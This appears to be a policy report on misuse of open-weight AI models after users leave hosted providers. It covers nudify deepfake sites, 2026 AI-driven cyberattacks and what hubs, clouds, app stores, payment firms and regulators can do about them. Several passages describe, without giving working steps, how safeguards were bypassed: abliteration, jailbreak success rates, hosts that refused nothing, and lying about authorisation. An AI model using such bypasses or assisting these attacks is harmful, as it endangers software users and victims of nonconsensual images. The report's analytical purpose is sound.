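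The comparison is only suggestive, because the Grok count includes bikini pictures, which the 4chan count might not, and nobody has counted what the nudify sites produced in the same weeks. Grok also put the image in front of the victim and her followers at once, which the nudify sites did not. Some users may have wanted that public humiliation more than the image itself.

The fall in requests also does not show that people gave up. Some may have lost interest once the news coverage faded, and others may have moved to nudify sites. The traffic figure for those sites is an average for December to March, so it would not show such a move.

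### After MrDeepfakes closed

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened after MrDeepfakes, a major deepfake pornography forum, shut down. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The forum closed a week later, and its operators said that an important supplier had stopped serving it.

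Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked activity on 4chan and two other sites that they did not name. They compared each section that hosted AI-made sexual images with a combination of other pornographic sections of the same site, whose combined activity had followed a similar path before the two events. They used the difference in activity afterwards to estimate the effect.

| Section | Change in weekly posts compared with the estimate |
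|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 |
| Site B, fakes | +17, not significant |
| Site B, celebrities | −65, not significant |

No section showed a significant fall, and the three largest increases were bigger than any the researchers found in the same test on unaffected sections. They conclude that the closure and the new law mainly moved activity to other sites.

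The timing makes this less certain. Activity on Site A began to rise in March, before either event and in the month Britain began enforcing its Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, and its increase began as the site was recovering. With only nine comparison sections for 4chan, the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.10.

MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Site A alone gained more than five times that. Unless former MrDeepfakes users became far more active after they moved, most of the increase must have come from somewhere else. The study did not track individual users, so it does not show how many moved and how many stopped.

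MrDeepfakes was also a site for sharing and commissioning videos, not a provider of AI models. Its closure removed an audience and a market, but users kept the tools. A hosted provider that refuses a request withholds the tool itself, which could have a larger effect on someone with no technical skill.

### A period without open image models

Nobody can say how much of the abuse since 2022 would have happened without open image models, but the models clearly made it easier. Nudify operators got a capable model for free. Otherwise, they would have had to train their own or find a hosted provider willing to supply them.

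Some of the abuse would have happened without open models. Face-swap programs and DeepNude came before Stable Diffusion, and programmers might have kept improving them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* points out that people have also used closed models from Google and OpenAI to make such images. A large hosted service with weak safeguards can supply millions of them without any bypass, as Grok did. If there had been no open models, a company might have built a business on the demand for these images sooner.

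The effect of the hosted services' refusals is just as hard to isolate. It would help to know what people did after a hosted service refused to make a sexual image of somebody they knew. Some went on to a nudify site and some did not, but neither the provider nor the nudify site can tell which of the people refused became the site's customers.

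## Cyberattacks with downloadable models in 2026

Old models are good enough to make fake nudes, but in hacking the newest models can do things that older ones cannot. Because downloadable models lag behind the most capable ones, defenders can use that time to repair software before attackers get the same abilities. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with a model it did not release to the public. By the end of August, anyone could download a model with similar hacking abilities.

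### A head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Fasano and colleagues, it was the first AI model that could build complete, sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) on its own. Chmura writes in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) that Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive work.

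Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long. Restricting access can be worthwhile even if the restriction is bound to fail, provided it lasts long enough for defenders to do something useful. Anthropic could choose who got early access, but the length of their head start depended on when a competitor published a comparable model.

Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a flaw protects nobody until the developer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Suppose developers fix 70% of the flaws in time and 80% of users install each fix. The share of openings that defenders have closed is then

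0.7 × 0.8 = 56%

and attackers can still use the other 44%. These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would make the protection smaller than the number of flaws found suggests.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

In mid-August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on ExploitBench, which tests developing exploits for real vulnerabilities.

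During the delay, selected security partners could use the model. This was Glasswing's approach, but for two weeks instead of almost five months. Z.ai also presented the public release as a defensive measure and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public.

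*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent verification programmes. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best available, but Z.ai still released GLM-5.3's weights.

It also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the programmer jyn (2026) estimated that the hardware to run it at home cost between $5,000 and $15,000. Within about a week of the model's release, another group published a copy with the refusals removed and reported that it refused nothing on a standard safety test. jyn concluded that Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar programme at OpenAI, were running out of time, but that defenders could use the same kind of model to find and fix flaws faster than people can.

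### What testers found

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how often GLM-5.3 could build a working exploit. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards, which worked 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

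The comparison of safeguards matters most for people who use GLM-5.3 through a host, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals entirely.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so results from other testers matter. CAISI reported on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing exploits as GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

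Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-step attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

Irregular also found that some tests may overstate how well a model can find flaws in software it has never seen. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had recalled parts of the original code from its training, which could help it notice what had changed. It did so even when told not to output memorised code. Closed models do this too, so it doesn't necessarily inflate GLM-5.3's scores relative to theirs.

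The testers broadly agree that GLM-5.3 gave the public a level of hacking skill previously offered only by closed models, though it was still about half a year behind the best of them.

### From a published fix to a working exploit

When developers fix a flaw in open-source software, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw and attack users who don't have the update yet. This used to take a lot of time and expertise.

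*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of GLM-5.3. Epoch AI gave the model up to 48 hours to attack each new version of Firefox, using only information available when Mozilla released that version. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could take files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

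Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch spent over $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including the test environment and early experiments. An attacker who had to repeat all of that work for the same six versions would pay more than $16,000 per version. Attackers who shared their tools or used the same setup on many more versions would pay much less per version.

Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch also spent around $100,000 on them. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder.

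Epoch paid hosts to run GLM-5.3. No host, including Z.ai, refused a request, and the requests triggered no safeguards. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers. The experiment is therefore an example of users bypassing AI gatekeepers without running a model locally, even though several companies could have stopped the work.

These results complicate the case for early access. Programmes such as Glasswing lead to many more fixes, and attackers can use each fix to locate the flaw it repaired. Early access still helps if users install the fixes quickly, but it can harm those who wait. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can deliver them, and that they deliver them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but that is still longer than the 12 to 48 hours the model needed.

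An attacker may not even need to see the fix. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it concerned. In a similar case in October, researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites. Dan Lorenc, whose company learned in advance that a PHP problem was coming, said his team found the same flaw on its own that night. His company later shipped the fix early, and the secrecy ended more than six hours sooner than planned, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

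*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit the flaws about 12 hours before the fix came out. In November, Google discovered an AI framework built to turn security patches into exploits, according to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026).

### The PaperCut campaign

The clearest case of a large attack with an open-weight model began within days of GLM-5.3's release, though the attacker used a different model. On 27 August, the maker of PaperCut, a program that manages printers in schools and offices, published a notice about security flaws. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian began working to exploit them. GreyNoise, a security company that had been watching one of the attacker's servers since July, reconstructed what happened almost minute by minute.

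| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker starts with an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full administrator control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Hundreds of AI agents start the main campaign and break into 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

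The agents broke into at least 440 systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the systems were in the education sector, probably because so many schools use PaperCut. The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, about 3% of those identified, though GreyNoise notes that the attacker had not yet followed up on all the others. An ordinary web firewall stopped at least one attack.

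The agents ran on a DeepSeek model through Codex, OpenAI's software for programming agents. Codex can operate another company's model, and OpenAI's refusals don't apply when it does. Switching to an open-weight model removed the provider's control, but the attacker didn't fully control the agents either. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, starting with Russia and China, but the agents broke into systems in some of them, including China and Kazakhstan.

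### Artex and the official warnings

Most official warnings that autumn concerned Artex, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools so that the model can carry out an attack step by step. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, published it in the summer for testing one's own defences. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals and governments had been using it since at least August, and that in some attacks they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

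The FBI's alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another attack, on customers of a cloud backup service, led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 connected organisations. Martin notes that Artex was also reportedly behind an October break-in at the European Commission.

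Artex's developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, but other people had already copied it, and the program kept spreading. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596, or about 90%, first appeared after the code's removal. The count does not measure attacks, because some panels belong to researchers and companies testing their own systems.

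On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in attacks that had begun in September. It found that tools like Artex work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. Yet none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. Attackers could now find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

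Glasswing was meant to address a different danger. Finding unknown flaws in widely used software does not help an organisation that never changed a leaked password. Chmura had predicted in April that attacks on known but unrepaired flaws would increase, and Saxe had argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run models could help criminals with many ordinary tasks instead of one hard one. The NCSC's findings support both claims.

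The FBI widened its warning on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), where "super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI. It described Artex as one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks, and said that such campaigns had targeted governments, police and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI listed 102 internet addresses connected with the activity and urged organisations to automate basic responses, such as cutting off an affected system.

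The FBI named no victims or culprits. Skinner (2026) also reports, in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, that CISA, the US agency that protects civilian networks, had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. Neither agency gave a number, and the NCSC did not say how large the marked rise it reported was.

Some of the rise may come from better detection. Attacks with these frameworks are noisy, and Artex often leaves its name in a victim's records, so investigators can recognise them more easily than attacks by someone who only asks a chatbot for advice. People can also blame AI too readily. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence emerged that Artex caused the series of failures that hit Microsoft 365, American banks and air traffic in November.

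### Lambert's change of view

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that fears about hacking with open-weight models had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected more attacks in that case, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

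He thought the people warning of disaster had made a prediction that events could prove wrong. One of his examples was the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got Mythos.

A rush of serious vulnerabilities and break-ins followed, which some experts called "Black October" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #84*). In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier argument but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole industry would have to change how it worked with software. He also gave more credit to those who had soberly predicted such a period.

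He remained fairly optimistic because people were finding and fixing the flaws, and because the disruption had mostly stayed with companies that run large digital products. He cited Epoch's Firefox study to point out that an exploit is only one part of an attack, since the attacker still has to get people to visit the web page that carries it. He took reports of overworked emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working, but they could equally mean that it was close to its limit.

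Lambert's view of how disruptive AI hacking would be changed more than his view of the role of open models. This was reasonable, because the researchers who found the PHP flaws, October's biggest scare, had used a hosted model, so the scare was not evidence against open ones.

His early argument had two weaknesses that he did not address in the later piece. First, GreyNoise's findings on the PaperCut campaign were public by 10 September, so there was already evidence of a large attack using an open-weight model, although not GLM-5.3. Second, the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release cannot show what would have happened if Mythos had leaked in April, because defenders had spent the months in between fixing flaws with Mythos's help. If that work kept September calm, the calm is evidence that withholding the model was useful.

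A quiet month is also too short a test, because attackers need time to adapt their tools, and victims may take weeks to discover a break-in and longer to disclose it. Less than a month after Lambert's second piece, the NCSC published its account of the rise, which it dated to September, before his first piece. But it didn't attribute the rise to GLM-5.3 or describe the kind of disaster that Wiblin had feared.

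### Which models the attackers used

Public evidence shows that attackers use open-weight models, but not that these models caused most of the autumn's rise. The NCSC mentioned both open models and illegal resellers, but did not estimate the share of each. Identifying Artex as the framework behind an attack does not show whether the attacker used an open-weight model, because Artex can work with any large language model, as Greig (2026) explains in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.

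| Case | Model | How the attacker or tester reached it |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut campaign | DeepSeek, open-weight | Own machines or a host; GreyNoise does not specify |
| Artex campaigns | Could be any model | Unknown |
| Break-ins at 14 or more companies by a hacker in Addis Ababa | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, closed | The providers' own services, by lying about permission |
| Epoch's Firefox tests | GLM-5.3, open-weight | Hosts, including Z.ai |

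Timing alone doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused the rise in attacks. Its weights came out in late August and the NCSC saw attacks rise from September, but Artex had appeared only weeks earlier and was spreading at the same time. AI-driven attacks had also begun before the weights were public. Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that researchers had uncovered in the week of Z.ai's announcement. If GLM-5.3's new skills had driven the rise, I would expect more attacks on new or difficult flaws. The NCSC saw attacks on familiar weaknesses, which older open-weight models could probably exploit too.

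Cost does not always favor downloadable models either. DeepSeek's low prices make it affordable to search many targets thoroughly, which uses a lot of tokens. But hosted access costs an attacker even less if somebody else pays for it. *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (Ticong, 2026) mentions malware that hijacks logged-in Claude sessions.

Criminals also look for companies' unprotected connections to hosted models. GreyNoise set up a fake AI system as bait and recorded 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. Some of the attackers were searching for badly configured proxies, servers that pass a company's requests on to models such as OpenAI's or Google's. Anyone who finds one may be able to use those models at the company's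 expense. These sessions are evidence of strong demand for free access to hosted models, but the attackers might want to resell that access or use it for ordinary programming rather than hacking.

Models still refuse harmful requests made from a stolen account, which gives attackers a reason to prefer open models. The hacker in Addis Ababa got around these refusals, so this reason is weaker than it seems. Attackers may also use both, for instance a stolen Claude account to write a difficult piece of code and a cheap open model to try it on thousands of targets. An investigator who identified only the open model would overstate the role of open weights in the attack.

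Records from attackers' own servers, like those GreyNoise obtained, are probably the best evidence of how attackers get access to models. They can show which model the attackers used and sometimes whose account was billed. Providers could add what they know about stolen accounts that criminals used for hacking. If resold access turned out to be common, providers could do more to prevent it by better protecting keys and logins. If attackers mostly rented open-weight models, the companies hosting those models could screen requests. Neither measure would affect attackers who run models on their own machines.

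## Gatekeepers that remain: model hubs, clouds, app stores and payment firms

Most people who leave a hosted provider still depend on other companies. Someone who runs a model at home first has to download it, usually from a hub. Someone without a powerful computer has to rent one or find a host. A nudify service needs a way to reach customers and take their money. Any of these companies can refuse service, but most know far less than the hosted provider did about what the user is doing.

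### Model hubs

A hub can examine the files people upload and the descriptions they write for them. It can delete a model, close an account or make users accept conditions before they download, but it cannot see what anyone later asks the model to do.

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). All three tags mean that somebody has removed the model's safeguards. Abliteration, the most common method on the site, alters the weights to remove the model's ability to refuse. WYSU (2026) reported in May that the hub listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Use may not have grown tenfold, because one popular model can have dozens of altered versions.

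Hugging Face prohibits content designed to "gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that tries to generate malicious code, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader, Audnai, had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another GLM-5.3 model from Audnai, with the same name but without the words "for offensive cyber", stayed up. Audnai says this second model refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

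The hub also kept some models with more explicit labels, including a GLM-5.3 derivative described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its creators say that in tests it produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a victim types. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one such model and left others.

The hub would find it hard to draw a consistent line. If it judges models by their labels, uploaders can rename them. If it judges them by what they can do, it might have to remove the original GLM-5.3 too, which refused none of the simulated attacks in Irregular's tests. GitHub, which hosts software, considers a project's settings, documentation and marketing together when deciding whether the project was built to make non-consensual sexual images. It allows security tools that are useful for both attack and defence, but may restrict one during a widespread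 attack.

Defenders of these models argue that removing refusals does not make a model harmful in itself. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, developer of the removal tool Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine". He says most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*) and objects to a handful of AI companies deciding what is acceptable (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*).

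Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. But he sees a difference between a criminal who personally removes a model's safeguards and a website that offers the unrestricted model to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish abliteration, would like people to be able to customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

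The defence is convincing about the models themselves, since a security team and a criminal can use the same file, but less so about distribution, because a hub can restrict a model to vetted researchers. Deleting altered copies would still do little to stop skilled users. Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and could tamper with the safeguards of all of them, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Someone who can do this needs only the original model, which the hub has no reason to delete.

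Users can also go to another hub. In November 2026 the security firm Malspark found five model collections on Hugging Face with files that would attack the people who downloaded them, through either a Windows trojan or hidden instructions to AI agents. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found an identical copy of one file still available from Ollama, with 173 downloads. At least four of the five collections advertised uncensored models, so people who leave a hosted provider to avoid refusals also take on a security risk.

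Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could change how the model hub enforces its rules. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) reports that the chipmaker announced the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September. Nvidia can afford far more moderation than Hugging Face can alone, and a scandal could hurt it more. But it also sells the chips that many people use to run models, so it benefits when downloadable models spread.

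### When the hub runs the model

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small web apps that let visitors use a model without downloading it. The hub has much more control over these apps because they run on its service and can check each request.

In June 2026, the European watchdog AI Forensics tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face. It gave them an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain request to undress her. Seven of the nine top tools complied, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). A single prompt can show that a tool lacks a basic safeguard, but not how often people abuse it.

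*Unmoderated by Design* also gives some evidence of that. Of the requests AI Forensics monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking the images they produced. Hugging Face's policy forbids such images, and in this case the company could enforce it much as a hosted provider does.

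### Payment firms

A payment firm knows which business it is paying and how much, but not what customers ask a model to make. Because it can stop serving the business, it can influence the business's rules, though it could never enforce them on individual users.

Civitai, the hub for image models, banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" that Hawkins and colleagues had earlier counted on Civitai. The two counts cover different sets of models, and neither includes copies on smaller sites or private disks. They suggest that the public supply shrank, but the reuploaded models could easily have included much of what people wanted most.

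Hugging Face removed some of these models after journalists sent it links. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found a user with more than a dozen LoRAs (small add-on files for image models) made to produce fake nudes of public figures. Most of the accounts from Transformer's 2025 investigation still existed, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content.

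Hugging Face has relied heavily on other people to find such files. When Transformer asked in 2025 what it was doing about them, the company invited people to report them on the site or by email (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model through the site opens a public discussion. Someone who has found a tool for making fake nudes of herself may well want to avoid that.

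Payment firms have the most power over businesses that sell abuse, such as nudify sites. A site can get round them by accepting cryptocurrency or disguising what it sells, but it will probably lose customers who only want to pay by card. Payment firms have almost no power over an anonymous user who gives a file away.

### App stores and search engines

An app store can inspect an app before offering it and remove it later. But a nudify app usually sends the photograph to its own server, so the store doesn't see what users upload or what they get back.

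Apple and Google both prohibit apps that create sexualised images of people. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could digitally undress women, at least down to a bikini. Android Authority reported that many disappeared after the report but several remained. It added that the stores take up to 30% of what customers spend inside the apps, so they lose money by enforcing their rules.

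The group looked again in April. This time Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. The group's list included 31 apps that the stores had rated suitable for minors. Typing "AI NS" into Apple's search box produced the suggestion "image to video ai nsfw". Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reported that both companies also ran advertisements for similar apps.

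Ticong (2026) reports in *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads* that the apps in the group's research were downloaded 483 million times in total. Some of those downloads were probably for other kinds of image editing, and one person can download several apps.

These investigations show that one round of removals was not enough, but not whether the supply of nudify apps shrank overall, since the group did not repeat an identical search. An app's operator can submit a new app or send customers to a website, and the nudify websites already had about 40 million visitors a month. Removal probably works best against people who would download an app on impulse but wouldn't look for a website.

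Those websites depend in turn on search engines. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images. For 22 members, the researchers found what they call gateway pages, which put a link to a nudify app beside a politician's portrait or biography.

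For 26 members, the search index still listed pages from domains that had gone offline, some because the authorities had seized them. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove a domain's results automatically after a seizure. They also propose legally requiring app stores, payment firms, hosts and companies that register domains to check whom they serve.

### Clouds and customer checks

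A third-party host can refuse requests and monitor use just as the original provider could, but no host refused when Epoch AI paid for attacks on Firefox.

A cloud company that rents out bare machines is in a weaker position because the customer installs the model and sends requests to it directly. The company knows who opened the account, how they pay, which machines they rent and how much data they send. It normally doesn't read what the model writes, and many customers rent a machine for that reason.

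A cloud company can run know-your-customer checks, asking for proof of identity and sometimes for the purpose of the work, as banks do before they open an account. Casper and colleagues list such checks among the safeguards that a developer can apply when it controls access to its model, but not after people have downloaded it. A cloud company could reintroduce the checks when those people rent its machines.

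Identity checks catch people on a blacklist and deter some who don't want to give their names, but they are much worse at detecting a harmful purpose. Even the full GLM-5.3 can run on one large rented server, and a criminal's order for that server looks the same as a start-up's. Checks aimed at unusually large orders would mostly find companies that train models, because misuse takes far less computing power than training.

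Knowing the customer's identity is more useful after an attack. If investigators trace the attack to a rented machine, the cloud company can shut the machine down and tell the police who paid for it. The customer can avoid this by using a stolen identity, a reseller or a cloud company in a country that doesn't cooperate.

People who run a model on their own hardware avoid customer checks by clouds and hosts. A shop could record who buys a powerful graphics card, but people also buy these cards for games and video editing, and the shop has no contact with the buyer when a model later runs on the card. Customer checks are more effective for the largest open-weight models, because few individuals can afford the hardware and many who want to misuse one will need a cloud or host. The checks become less effective as smaller models become good enough for the same task.

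### Export controls

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step that users or developers cannot easily avoid and that someone within the government's reach controls.

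Access to a hosted model is one such step. The US order of June 2026, which required a licence for foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, led Anthropic to switch off both models for everybody. No order could do that to GLM-5.3, because nobody can switch off all the copies. Controls on hosted access therefore work best on models that already have a gatekeeper, and they give those models' customers a reason to move to models without one.

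Publication is another possible chokepoint, because until then only the developer has the weights. A government could require a licence before release and attach conditions to it. Casper and colleagues describe two measures that such conditions might include. One is staged release, in which the developer first gives limited access and watches for unexpected uses. The other is leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

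Filtering the training data has the unusual advantage of affecting every copy of a model, including those on private machines. Some studies have used it to considerably reduce what models know about biological risks, but one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss did not work. It may be less suitable for preventing hacking, because the knowledge attackers need overlaps with what defenders need.

A US licence would bind American developers, but most of the leading open-weight models come from China. For those, the United States has to either limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy or restrict what American companies do with the models. Chip limits could delay future models but would not affect those already released. The House chairs' proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work would restrict their use by American companies.

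### The EU ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban as covering "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states, added the ban in March 2026 to the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, and the Parliament put forward a similar one.

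The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers companies that offer a tool made for this purpose, companies that offer a more general tool without reasonable safety measures, and deployers who use a tool to create the material. Providers based elsewhere must comply if they offer their systems in the EU.

General image models remain legal. According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, an association of hotlines that receive reports of child abuse images, the ban covers a general system if it lacks adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images without significant technical modification. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, describes a similar test for images of adults. A website that undresses a woman in response to one plain sentence would seem to fail that test, while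 a model that can do so only after someone adds a special LoRA might pass.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission sent questions on the ban's first day to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudification apps off their services. The announcement did not mention Hugging Face or any other model hub.

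How the ban applies to open-weight models is less certain. Alexandersson, who writes for a Swedish digital-rights group, points out that the Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't cover prohibited systems. In his reading, someone who makes a LoRA for undressing people and shares it in the EU breaks the law. He thinks the law is less clear for people who distribute only a model's weights, because the ban concerns AI systems and weights are only part of a system. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, could settle some of this.

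Alexandersson also says the ban binds private individuals, even at home. This is doubtful, because the Act generally exempts people from the duties of deployers when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. He himself expects national criminal law to deal with most such cases. Those laws differ between countries, but they can apply whichever model someone used.

Authorities can't use the ban to disable a model that someone has already downloaded, but they can act against people who keep sharing the file and companies that build services on it. Police may also find images on a computer after a victim complains or during another investigation. The ban could therefore make these tools harder for new users to find, but it would have little effect on existing users until someone discovered what they had made. INHOPE notes that the ban also doesn't remove images already in circulation.

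In June 2026 Transformer reported that sharing such images was illegal in both Britain and the United States, but that neither country had yet banned distributing tools like the LoRAs on Hugging Face. Britain had passed a law to do so but had not brought it into force.

### Which safeguards these firms can replace

Only a host that runs the model can do most of what the original provider did to prevent misuse. The other firms can mainly limit who gets a model and who makes money from it.

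| Safeguard lost | Who could partly replace it | Where the replacement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of requests and answers | Third-party hosts; hubs that run models, as in Spaces | The user rents a bare machine or owns one |
| Monitoring of accounts | Hosts; clouds, from payments and traffic | Clouds normally do not see what the model writes |
| Bans | Hosts, clouds and hubs | The user opens another account or already has the file |
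| Reports to the police | Hosts; clouds, after an attack | The customer used a false identity |
| Repair of safeguards | Hosts and hubs, by switching to a safer version | Old copies keep the flaw |
| Withdrawal of the model | Hosts, hubs and app stores | Copies on private disks and other sites still work |

Payment firms are not in the table because none of the provider's safeguards resembles what they do. They can make it harder to profit from selling abuse, which affects nudify sites but not someone who makes images for private use.

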